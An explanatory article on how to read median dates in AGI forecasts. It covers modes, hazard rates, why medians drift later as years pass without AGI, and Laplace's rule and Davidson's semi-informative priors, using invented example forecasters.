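# Median dates in AGI forecasts: what they leave out and why they move as time passes

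## What does a forecast of "50% by 2036" state?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived, but researchers, company heads, survey respondents and users of forecasting websites still publish estimates of when it will, which people in the field call timelines. Most timelines reach the public as a single year, such as 2030, 2036 or 2045.

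A forecast of "50% by 2036" means that the forecaster thinks AGI is exactly as likely to arrive by the end of 2036 as it is to arrive later or never. The forecast is based, at least implicitly, on a probability distribution. She does not know the arrival date, the date on which AI first reaches the milestone in question, so she spreads 100% of probability over all the dates she thinks possible and may set some aside for AGI never arriving. She is not predicting that AGI will arrive in 2036, and she may well think another year is more likely.

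### A forecast in a table

The table gives an invented forecast, dated to the end of 2026. Its numbers serve only to illustrate the terms.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it | Yearly chance, given no arrival before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2028 | 6% | 9% | 6.2% |
| 2029 | 8% | 17% | 8.8% |
| 2030 | 7% | 24% | 8.4% |
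| 2031 | 6% | 30% | 7.9% |
| 2032 | 5% | 35% | 7.1% |
| 2033 | 5% | 40% | 7.7% |
| 2034 | 4% | 44% | 6.7% |
| 2035 | 3% | 47% | 5.4% |
| 2036 | 3% | 50% | 5.7% |
| 2037–2046 | 20% | 70% | |
| 2047–2100 | 20% | 90% | |
| After 2100 | 2% | 92% | |
| Never | 8% | | |

The third column is the cumulative probability, a running total of the second column. The median is the date when this total reaches 50%, here the end of 2036. Other percentiles are defined the same way. The 10% date is early in 2029 and the 90% date is the end of 2100. The period between them is the 80% interval, which forecasters often quote to show how unsure they are.

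The mode is the single most likely year. In this forecast it is 2029, seven years before the median, and the chance that AGI arrives in that year is only 8%. The forecaster gives only a 17% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2029, even though it is her most likely year. AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but could arrive very late, so the distribution has a long right tail, and such distributions tend to peak well before their median. If two people held this same distribution and one quoted the mode while the other quoted the median, they would appear to disagree by seven years.

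The last column needs a little more care. It gives the hazard rate: the chance of arrival in the next short period, given that arrival has not happened yet. When the period is a year, "yearly chance" will do as a name. To get it, divide the probability for the year by whatever probability is left at the year's start:

yearly chance = (chance of arrival in that year) ÷ (1 − chance of arrival before that year)

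The years 2032 and 2033 both have 5% in the second column. But 70% of the probability is left at the start of 2032 and only 65% at the start of 2033, so the yearly chances in the fourth column are 5/70, or 7.1%, and 5/65, or 7.7%. The second column shows the probabilities the forecaster assigns at the end of 2026. The fourth shows the probability she should assign to each year when it begins, if AGI has not arrived and she has learned nothing else relevant.

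The median can also be calculated from the yearly chances. One minus a year's chance of AGI is the chance of getting through that year without it, and the median is the date at which the product of these numbers falls to 50%. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the product is 0.97 × 0.938 × 0.912 and so on, which comes to one half.

### Why forecasters rarely give a mean

The mean, or expected value, is the natural summary for most uncertain quantities, but it doesn't work for AGI dates. To calculate it, you multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results, but the last row of the table gives 8% to "never", which is not a date. The mean is infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date, however small its probability, and undefined if "never" counts as no date at all.

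One could leave out the cases in which AGI never comes and take the mean of the rest. This conditional mean exists as long as the tail is not too heavy, but it depends strongly on the part of the distribution that forecasters know least about. If arrival dates fall evenly within each period of the table, and the 2% in the row "after 2100" lies around 2150, the conditional mean is 2045. If that 2% lies around 3000 instead, the conditional mean is 2064. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion on whether a very late AGI would come in 2150 or in 3000, so it would be odd for that choice to change the headline number by nineteen years.

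The median has neither problem. It depends only on which outcomes fall beyond the halfway point, and "never" does. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of reader polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents chose among 21 answers that ran from 2026 through 2300 to "later" and "never". Anyone who chose "never" counted as one more person on the late side. The medians were 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts and 2038.5 for the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change.

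A published median depends on whether it includes the chance that AGI never arrives. If the forecaster in the table left that chance out, her median would be the date by which her probability reaches 46%, half of 92%, instead of 50%. That date is around September 2035, about sixteen months earlier, even though her beliefs are the same.

### What people mean by "a two-year timeline"

Few people say which statistic they mean when they give a timeline in conversation. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, Koby Lewis (2026) described being confused when people said they had a two-year timeline. He first considered the mean but rejected it for the reason just given. That left the conditional mean, the median or some other percentile. He guessed that most people mean the median, because that was the metric used in the sources he found that stated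 one: Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts; Manifold, a prediction market; Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI; and the surveys of AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts.

This is good evidence about published forecasts but rather weak evidence about what people mean in conversation. Organisations that define their terms have presumably thought about which statistic to use, while someone who gives a number casually may have no particular statistic in mind, as Lewis acknowledged. One of his readers replied that he usually thinks of the mode, which he noted makes timelines look shorter.

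Prominent statements are often no clearer. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His previous estimate had been three to five years. The article describes AGI as "potentially" arriving by 2028 and gives no probability. If "two to three years" is his median, he thinks AGI is at least as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2029. If it is the earliest date he takes seriously, he might agree with the forecaster in the table, who gives 17% by then. The change from his earlier estimate is easier to interpret. If he was reporting the same thing both times, it has come closer.

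### Kokotajlo's distribution of January 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known proponents of short timelines, and he publishes his whole distribution. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presented the January 2026 version in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The distribution covers when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

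His mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was December 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, 35% during the next US presidential term, 13% during the term after that, and 24% after January 2037, if at all. Most people would sum up his timeline as "2030", which leaves out that last 24%.

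The difference between mode and median also matters for reading the group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how superhuman AI might come about. In a note added that November, the group explained that 2027 had been its modal year at publication and that its members' medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers went on to miss this difference. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts.

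A forecast from a computer model can also include a date that is easily mistaken for the median. The AI Futures Project finds its median arrival date by running its model many times with different inputs and taking the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. Its "arrival date with median parameters" comes from a single run with every input set to its own median. The two dates can differ when a model has several interacting inputs, and the group reports that they sometimes differ significantly.

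The January distribution is already out of date as a forecast. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028. This is a probability for a fixed date, whereas a median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% has a median at the end of 2027. Someone who puts it at 35% has a later median, but the 35% alone does not determine how much later.

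### Medians for different milestones

These numbers can be compared only once it is clear which milestone each one refers to. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. "High-level machine intelligence", the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, requires that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed six endpoints that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of everyone on Earth.

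The choice of milestone makes a large difference even within one small group. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AI at the level of top experts. His colleague Eli Lifland's medians were early 2032 and January 2035. Comparing Kokotajlo's date for expert-level AI with Lifland's date for the coder would suggest that they were about a year apart, but they were four years apart on expert-level AI. Adding a standard number of years doesn't convert one median into the other, because the gap between the two milestones varies by forecaster. In the LessWrong discussion of the spring update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter placed the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did and expert-level AI later.

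A median can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat the number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. The group had not been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had already been making that assumption. Someone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is fairly likely could accept every technical judgement in such a forecast and still have a later median for when AGI will actually arrive.

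### One point, stated from one date

Suppose two forecasters mean the same milestone, the same conditions and the same statistic. One holds the distribution in the table. The other thinks AGI must wait for research that will take several years, and gives 1% to each year from 2027 to 2031 and 9% to each year from 2032 to 2036. Her total by the end of 2036 is also 50%, so both will publish "50% by 2036". But the first gives 3% to 2027 and a total of 30% by the end of 2031, while the second gives 1% and 5%. They could differ just as widely about the years after 2036, since the median fixes only that the remaining half of the probability falls in those years or on never. A government deciding whether to prepare within five years would get quite different advice from the two forecasters, but it couldn't see that difference from the median alone.

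A median date also depends on when the forecast was made. A median at the end of 2036 means a remaining wait of ten years if it was given at the end of 2026, but only five if it was given at the end of 2031. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster in the table learns nothing else about AI. She has to remove the 3% in her first row and scale up the other 97% to make 100% again. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is then 47/97, or 48.5%, so her median moves to about September 2037 if the probability for the following decade is evenly spread.

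## Why does a constant yearly chance move the median later every year?

When 2027 ended without AGI, the forecaster in the invented example above moved her median about nine months later, although she had learned nothing else about AI. We call this drift, meaning a change in the median that comes only from time passing without AGI arriving. It is separate from news, which is evidence about AI progress beyond the fact that AGI has not arrived.

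How fast a median moves depends on the chance the forecaster gives AGI of arriving in each year. The simplest case is a constant hazard, where that chance is the same every year if AGI hasn't arrived already. Her median then moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI.

### The remaining wait at 10% a year

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The chance of getting through n years without it is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, and her median is the date at which this has fallen to one half. For any yearly chance p, then, the remaining wait n (the time from the date of the forecast to its median) solves

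(1 − p)^n = 1/2

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 10%, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.105, or 6.6 years. As a check, the chance of no AGI is 53.1% after six years and 47.8% after seven, so it reaches 50% between them.

At the end of 2026, this forecaster's median will therefore be around the end of July 2033. If 2027 passes without AGI and she still thinks the yearly chance is 10%, the equation gives 6.6 years again, but she now counts from the end of 2027, so her median is July 2034. If AGI still hasn't come by the end of 2036 and she hasn't changed the yearly chance, her median will be July 2043. The wait stays the same because the equation doesn't include the date of the forecast.

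A yearly chance of 5% gives a median wait of 13.5 years, and 20% gives 3.1 years. For small chances, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate. It gives 14 years for 5% and 7 years for 10%, both about half a year too long. The equation can also be solved for the yearly chance. If a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance and has a median ten years away, that chance must be 1 − (1/2)^(1/10), or 6.7%.

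AGI could arrive on any day of the year, so it is often more convenient to treat time as continuous. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then the exponential curve e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. The median is ln 2 ÷ λ, according to *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. A yearly chance of 10% corresponds to a λ of 0.105, which is slightly above 0.10 because λ applies at each moment to the remaining probability of no arrival. The median is again 6.6 years.

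### Why the empty years don't count

It may seem strange that a forecaster can wait ten years for something and be no closer to it. But the chance of getting through another n years, given that she has already got through s of them, is

0.9^(s + n) ÷ 0.9^s = 0.9^n

The s cancels. Mathematicians call a distribution with this property memoryless.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes the same property in a different setting. He wanted to explain why AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, fail more often on longer tasks. He used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve, though Ord ran no formal statistical comparison. In this model, each agent has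 a half-life, which Ord describes as "the median remaining lifespan starting at any time". An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour of a task and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting through the second.

The same mathematics applies to AGI forecasts, with arrival in place of failure and calendar years in place of minutes of work. The half-life is then the forecaster's median remaining wait. Ord's findings about agents are not evidence of when AGI will arrive or whether its yearly chance of arriving is constant.

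The constant-hazard forecaster's median moves later by exactly one year each year because she treats the yearly chance as known. Someone rolling a ten-sided die that she knows is fair learns nothing about the next roll from twenty rolls without a ten, but if she suspects that the die has no ten on it, those rolls are considerable evidence that she is right. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should likewise lower her estimate of it after a year without AGI, which moves her median later by more than a year.

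In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one commenter offered roughly this assumption as the natural model for someone who thinks the event could come at any time and has no reason to favour one date over another. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* is built on a version of it. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that Davidson treats each calendar year as one attempt at building AGI, with the same chance of success every time, but does not assume that anyone knows the chance.

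Ord also writes that a half-life of this kind is possible only for an exponential curve, which is true if the whole distribution of remaining waits has to stay the same, but not if only the median does. Lillo (2005), in *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties*, points out that the median remaining wait does not by itself determine a distribution. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks AI research will alternate forever between five slow years, with a yearly chance of 3%, and five fast years, with a yearly chance of 10.3%. Any ten-year period contains five slow years and five fast ones, so the chance of getting through it without AGI is always about one half. Her median remaining wait is therefore always about ten years, the same as for a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of about 6.7%. But her chance for the next five years is 14% when a slow spell begins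 and 42% when a fast one does.

### Three forecasters who say 2036

Now take three forecasters who all say at the end of 2026 that their median is the end of 2036.

Nora's forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the end of 2036, with a standard deviation of 5 years. A small part of this curve lies before the end of 2026, when AGI can no longer arrive, so she cuts that part off and scales up the rest. This moves her median about seven weeks past the end of 2036. Carl's forecast has a constant hazard. Rita's hazard starts at zero at the end of 2026 and rises in proportion to the time since then, so it is twice as high after ten years as after five. The figures in the table follow from these three assumptions.

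| | Nora (normal) | Carl (constant hazard) | Rita (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in 2027 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Chance that it arrives by the end of 2031 | 13.9% | 29.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance of a wait of more than 20 years | 2.3% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Most likely single year | 2036 or 2037 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Remaining wait if nothing has come by the end of 2031 | 6.0 years | 10 years | 6.2 years |
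| Median stated then | End of 2037 | End of 2041 | March 2038 |
| Remaining wait if nothing has come by the end of 2036 | 3.4 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Median stated then | May 2040 | End of 2046 | February 2041 |

Carl is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist about the speed of AI. He thinks AGI is about five times as likely to arrive in 2027 as Nora does, and nearly ten times as likely as Rita does, but he also gives a higher chance than either of them to its being more than twenty years away. His most likely single year is 2027, because AGI can first arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. He gives 6.7% to 2027 and 6.2% to 2028, and the figure keeps falling slightly each year after that. If 2027 passes without AGI, his most likely year becomes 2028.

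Nora's forecast behaves differently because she has a fairly definite date in mind. By the end of 2036 she regards AGI as due, and her bell curve leaves little probability for a long delay. Her yearly chance climbs from 1.3% in 2027 to 13.7% in 2036, and it would reach 37% in 2046 if AGI still had not arrived. Rita's yearly chance also climbs, to 12% in 2036 and 24% in 2046, while Carl's stays at 6.7%.

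After five years without AGI, Carl's median is four years later than Nora's, even if neither has seen any other news. Both are consistent forecasters, meaning that their later forecasts equal their original distributions updated on what has happened since. Carl's later median therefore doesn't mean that something discouraged him but not Nora.

### How fast the median moves

The three cases follow from a single rule. Let S(t) be the chance, as the forecaster sees it at the outset, that AGI has not arrived by date t. At a later date s, if there is still no AGI, the part of her distribution that remains is S(s). Her median m is the date by which half of that remainder will be used up:

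S(m) = S(s)/2

*The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked, 2010) uses a general version of this equation, with any share in place of one half. The paper is about equipment reliability, where the "arrival" is a breakdown and engineers want to know how long a working part is likely to last.

Now let s move slightly later. The right-hand side of the equation falls, so m must also move later to keep the two sides equal. S falls at a rate equal to the hazard multiplied by what is left, which is how the hazard rate was defined. So the right-hand side falls at h(s) × S(s)/2 per year, where h(s) is the hazard today. The left-hand side falls at h(m) × S(m) for each year that m moves. Keeping the sides equal requires

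h(m) × S(m) × (speed of the median) = h(s) × S(s)/2

But S(m) and S(s)/2 are the same number, so they cancel, and

speed of the median = h(s) ÷ h(m)

The median moves at a speed equal to today's hazard, h(s), divided by the hazard at the median, h(m). *Characterization of Bathtub Distributions via Percentile Residual Life Functions* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Romo, 2010) gives this result in terms of the remaining wait, which changes at a rate of h(s) ÷ h(m) − 1, and credits it to a 1993 paper by R. L. Launer. The formula also holds for any other percentile if m is the date of that percentile.

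A year without AGI removes some probability from the front of the distribution. The median then has to move later, past half that amount of probability, to leave equal shares on either side. The thinner the probability is around the median, the further the median has to move.

With a constant hazard, today's rate equals the rate at the median, so the median moves one year later per year. With a rising hazard, today's rate is lower than the rate at the median, so the median moves by less than a year. For Rita, whose hazard is proportional to time, the speed is s ÷ m. At the end of 2031, five years have passed (s) and her median is 11.2 years after the starting point (m), so it is moving at 5/11.2, or 0.45 years per year. The next table gives the calculated speeds in months per year.

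| Date, if AGI has not arrived | Nora | Carl | Rita |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0.8 | 12 | 0 |
| End of 2031 | 3.7 | 12 | 5.4 |
| End of 2036 | 7.5 | 12 | 8.5 |

So even Nora and Rita should keep moving their dates later. Their remaining waits shrink because the dates move by less than a year each year. A forecaster whose median doesn't drift must have a hazard of zero today. Anyone who thinks AGI has some chance of arriving next year and some chance of arriving later has to move her median later if the year passes without AGI or any news about it.

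With a falling hazard, the median moves by more than a year per year. In the invented forecast from the first section, this happens in 2029 but not in 2027. The yearly chance is 3% in 2027 and 4% in 2037, when the forecaster gives the year 2 of the remaining 50 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 4 gives three quarters of a year, the nine months by which her median moved. Her yearly chance peaks at 8.8% in 2029. At the start of that year, her median is in the spring of 2039, where the yearly chance is only 4.4%. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2029, her median moves two full years, to the spring of 2041, because she had thought the next few years unusually promising and one of them has passed. *The Median Residual Lifetime* (Schmittlein and Morrison, 1981) proves that the remaining wait grows linearly in one family of falling hazards.

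A hazard can also rise for a while and then level off. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* modelled the creation of AI as a series of breakthroughs that must happen in order, each with its own constant hazard. Suppose AGI needs two, and each has a yearly chance of about 15.5% once work on it can begin. At the end of 2026, the median is then the end of 2036, the same as Carl's. The hazard of AGI starts at zero because both breakthroughs are still missing. It then becomes more likely each year that researchers have made the first one without anybody recognising it, so the hazard rises towards that of the second breakthrough alone. By calculation, the median is stationary at first, but is moving later by 8 months per year at the end of 2031 and 10 months per year at the end of 2036, so a forecaster with this model revises like Rita at first and more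 like Carl over time. The remaining wait falls from ten years to 7.1 and then 6.0 on those dates, but never falls below 4.1 years.

Suppose a forecaster expects a lull in AI progress followed by a recovery, so her hazard falls and then rises. Franco-Pereira and colleagues report Launer's proof that the remaining wait reaches its maximum before the hazard reaches its minimum. By the formula, the wait stops growing when today's hazard equals the hazard at the median date. In a lull, this happens while today's hazard is still falling and the hazard at the median date is already rising, so the minimum lies between the two dates. Her wait can therefore start to shrink while her hazard is still falling.

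If the hazard rises throughout, the median remaining wait shrinks, and Franco-Pereira and colleagues show that every other percentile of the wait shrinks too. But a reader can't infer from a shrinking median wait alone that the hazard rises throughout. The waits to all the low percentiles would have to shrink as well. In an example they construct, the hazard falls to zero before rising again, yet the median wait never grows.

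### Should Carl move his date now?

At the end of 2026, Carl knows that his median will be the end of 2037 in a year's time and the end of 2041 in five years' time, unless AGI arrives or he sees some news. This looks like a mistake, because if he already knows which way he will revise his forecast, it seems he should revise it now.

The worry has a reasonable basis. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, compares it to the familiar point that if traders knew a share was going to rise, they would already have bid up its price. He also quotes a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, about watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis takes this to mean that predictable revisions are a sign of poor reasoning, although Yudkowsky had the forecasting site Metaculus in mind and may have meant something narrower.

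The principle behind the objection is sound. Yudkowsky himself explains it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities you might hold afterwards has to equal the probability you hold now. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Let H be a claim and E a possible observation. Then

P(H) = P(H, given E) × P(E) + P(H, given not E) × P(not E)

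The left-hand side is today's probability. The right-hand side is the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to come about.

Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and let E be its arrival during 2027. Carl's probability for H is 50%. If AGI arrives in 2027, which he thinks 6.7% likely, his probability goes to 100%. If it doesn't, there are nine years left at the same yearly chance, and his probability falls to 1 − (1/2)^0.9, or 46.4%. The average is

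6.7% × 100% + 93.3% × 46.4% = 6.7% + 43.3% = 50%

Carl is 93.3% sure that his probability for 2036 will be lower in a year. He still satisfies the principle exactly, because the likely fall of 3.6 points balances the unlikely rise of 50 points, leaving an expected change of zero.

Lewis's main point is that the principle constrains the average of future probabilities but doesn't constrain how often they go up or down. He gives the example of constant-hazard questions, such as whether a head of state will die before a certain date. As the deadline approaches, a good forecaster will usually lower the probability a little and occasionally raise it a great deal. Lewis compares this to a financial option, which tends to lose value as its expiry date gets closer. A forecaster who anticipated the decline by going straight to 0% would be overconfident.

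### Why the median is different

Carl's median, unlike the fixed-date probability in Lewis's example, does have an expected change. But when he predicts that he will say "end of 2037" next year, he is considering only the worlds in which he will still be making forecasts, which leaves out the 6.7% in which AGI has arrived. His date will be later in every remaining world if there is no other news, but he doesn't yet know that he is in one of them. If he moved the date now, he would be assuming that AGI won't arrive in 2027 before the year has begun.

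Moving the date in advance would also have no natural stopping point. If Carl publishes the end of 2037 today and still assumes a constant yearly chance, he is claiming a chance of 6.1% instead of the 6.7% he believes. He can also foresee that if AGI hasn't arrived in a year, he would move the date to the end of 2038. By the same reasoning he should publish 2038 today, and then 2039. If he kept allowing in advance for every year without AGI, he would end up assuming that AGI never comes.

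Carl's date moves later on average even when we include the worlds where AGI arrives during the year. There is a 93.3% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 and his median moves one year later. There is a 6.7% chance that it arrives some time that year, about nine and a half years before his median. The average of these movements is about 0.3 years later. His mean arrival date, however, stays the same on average. It is now 14.4 years away, in mid-2041, and its average after a year, counting both kinds of world, is still mid-2041. The median need not stay the same on average, because it doesn't depend on how far away the dates on either side of it are.

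Carl can't avoid the problem by leaving his date alone, either. Suppose he keeps saying "end of 2036" because he has seen no reason to change it. At the end of 2027, with nine years left, an even chance by that date implies a yearly chance of 7.4%, up from 6.7%. At the end of 2031 it implies 12.9%, and at the end of 2035 it implies 50%. Each time he repeats the date, he is claiming a higher yearly chance than before, and he would need new evidence to justify it. Nora and Rita expected the yearly chance to rise anyway, so their forecasts included part of that increase from the start, while Carl's included none of it.

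Forecasters also get news, which may move their medians earlier. Lewis suggests that when a quantity has a lopsided distribution, new evidence will usually move the average closer to the old mode and occasionally move it far out along the tail. Most AGI distributions have a mode earlier than their median, so if Lewis is right, a forecaster should expect most news to make her date earlier and a few pieces of news to make it much later. This seems plausible for evidence about what kind of world she is in, such as whether current methods are reaching their limits. It doesn't describe the drift caused by time passing, because with a constant yearly chance the most likely year is always the next one, yet each year without AGI moves the average later. Changes in a forecaster's median combine both effects, so if it stays the same for a year, encouraging news may have offset a year of drift.

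A forecaster who keeps moving her date later may still be reasoning badly. Lewis says that steady movement in one direction can also come from underconfidence or from being slow to take in evidence. He thinks the way to tell the difference is to check a forecaster's record over many questions, for instance whether the things she called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. For AGI there is only one arrival to check. At the end of 2026, Carl's median is 2036, and he gives a 25% chance that he will still be waiting at the end of 2046. If he is, his median will have moved to 2056. His critics could then point to twenty revisions, all in the same direction, even though he could have been right about the yearly chance each time.

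## What happens to the median when the yearly chance is unknown, or AGI may never come?

Carl keeps his yearly chance at 6.7% however many years pass without AGI. He seems too certain of that number, given that nobody has built AGI. A more realistic forecaster is unsure whether the yearly chance is high or low, and lowers her estimate as the years pass.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is either 20% or 2%, with even odds between the two. The chance of getting through five years without AGI is 33% (0.8^5) if the yearly chance is 20%, and 90% if it is 2%. So if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, she should think the 2% figure 2.8 times as likely as the 20% figure. Her estimate of the chance for the coming year, averaged over both possibilities, falls from 11% to 6.8%. Over those five years, her median moves sixteen years, from the spring of 2035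 to the spring of 2051, although she has seen no news about AI progress.

Years without AGI are strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they do little to distinguish between low ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made this point in *Intelligence Explosion* about the 56 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for AI as a field. At a yearly chance of 10%, 56 years without AI would have had a probability of only 0.3%. At 1% the probability is 57%, and at one in a million it is almost 100%. They concluded that the record hardly helps in choosing between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million.

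### A forecaster who doesn't know the rate

Two possible values are too few to be realistic. Una, a fourth forecaster with a median at the end of 2036, spreads her belief over every possible hazard rate λ. She thinks low rates more likely than high ones, and her average rate is 0.1 a year. The simplest such distribution is exponential, with density 10e^(−10λ).

For any particular rate, the chance of no AGI after t years is e^(−λt), just as it was for Carl. Una averages this over all the rates she considers possible:

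S(t) = ∫ 10e^(−10λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 10 ÷ (10 + t)

This reaches one half after ten years. To find her median m after s years without AGI, set S(m) equal to half of S(s), as in the previous section. That gives 10 + m = 2 × (10 + s), or

m = 10 + 2s

Una's median therefore moves two years later every year. Her remaining wait, m − s, is ten years plus the time she has already waited.

| | Carl (known rate) | Una (unknown rate) |
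|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in 2027 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Chance of a wait of more than 20 years | 25% | 33% |
| Remaining wait if nothing has come by the end of 2031 | 10 years | 15 years |
| Median stated then | End of 2041 | End of 2046 |
| Remaining wait if nothing has come by the end of 2036 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Median stated then | End of 2046 | End of 2056 |
| Chance for the following year, stated then | 6.7% | 4.8% |

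Compared with Carl, Una gives AGI a higher chance of arriving next year, because she thinks the yearly rate might be high, and a higher chance of taking more than twenty years, because she thinks the rate might be low. If AGI doesn't come soon, she gradually stops believing in the high rates.

Una is a consistent forecaster, even though moving her median back two years for every year that passes makes her look repeatedly wrong. Her probabilities balance as Carl's did. She gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. During 2027, that figure has a 9.1% chance of rising to 100%, if AGI arrives, and a 90.9% chance of falling to 45%, if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average to 50%.

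She is also certain that AGI will arrive eventually, yet her mean arrival date is infinitely far away because she gives enough weight to very low rates, which imply very long waits.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Una's starting distribution came from nowhere in particular. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a general way to choose one. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. Laplace assumed that the chance of success is the same on every trial but unknown, and that at the outset every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After N failures and no successes, his rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at

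1 ÷ (N + 2)

The 2 can be read as two imaginary trials before the real ones began, one a success and the other a failure.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) first applies this rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson counted each year after 1956 as a failed trial, which made 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

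Laplace's rule also gives a median. After N failures, the chance of n more is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 1 + n), which reaches one half when n = N + 1. So the median remaining wait is always one year more than the time already spent. At the end of 2026, after 70 failures, it is 71 years, which puts the median at the end of 2097. This is Una's formula with 71 in place of 10, and each year without AGI again moves the median two years later. Laplace's rule gives Una's forecast if we count only the nine years from 2018 to 2026. Disagreement about when serious work on AGI began can therefore move the median by sixty years.

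Davidson didn't accept the 20%, mainly because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, people at the Dartmouth workshop who followed the rule would have been 91% confident that AGI would arrive within ten years. The explainer also objects that the answer depends on how long a trial is. In the 1956 forecast, using one trial per day instead of one per year raises the chance of AGI within the first year from 50% to 99.7%. But after 64 years of failures, the chance by 2036 is about 20% either way, and the length of a trial distorts that forecast less than the starting assumption of 50% does.

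### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the chance of success falls in later trials as failures accumulate. The regime start-time is the date from which to count failures, and the trial definition sets what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year. He called the results semi-informative priors because they use a little information about AI research but none about how close it is to succeeding.

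His distributions over the unknown chance are beta distributions, a family that includes Laplace's. If f is the first-trial probability, v the number of virtual successes and n the number of failures, they give

chance on the next trial = v ÷ (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case with a first-trial probability of f = 1/2 and v = 1 virtual success. In an example from Epoch AI, the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten, because more virtual successes represent more confidence in the original figure.

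Davidson's central calendar-year case uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of getting through the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

That leaves a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and puts the median 363 years away. The 64 years of failure have lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson therefore argued that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. Someone who puts the chance much below 5% because of that failure must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

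The first-trial probability is the most important input and the hardest to choose. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields were trying to build, and at past technologies that had transformed work and society. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give between a 1% and a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. He acknowledged that these comparisons are loose. Someone who chose different technologies could get quite different numbers.

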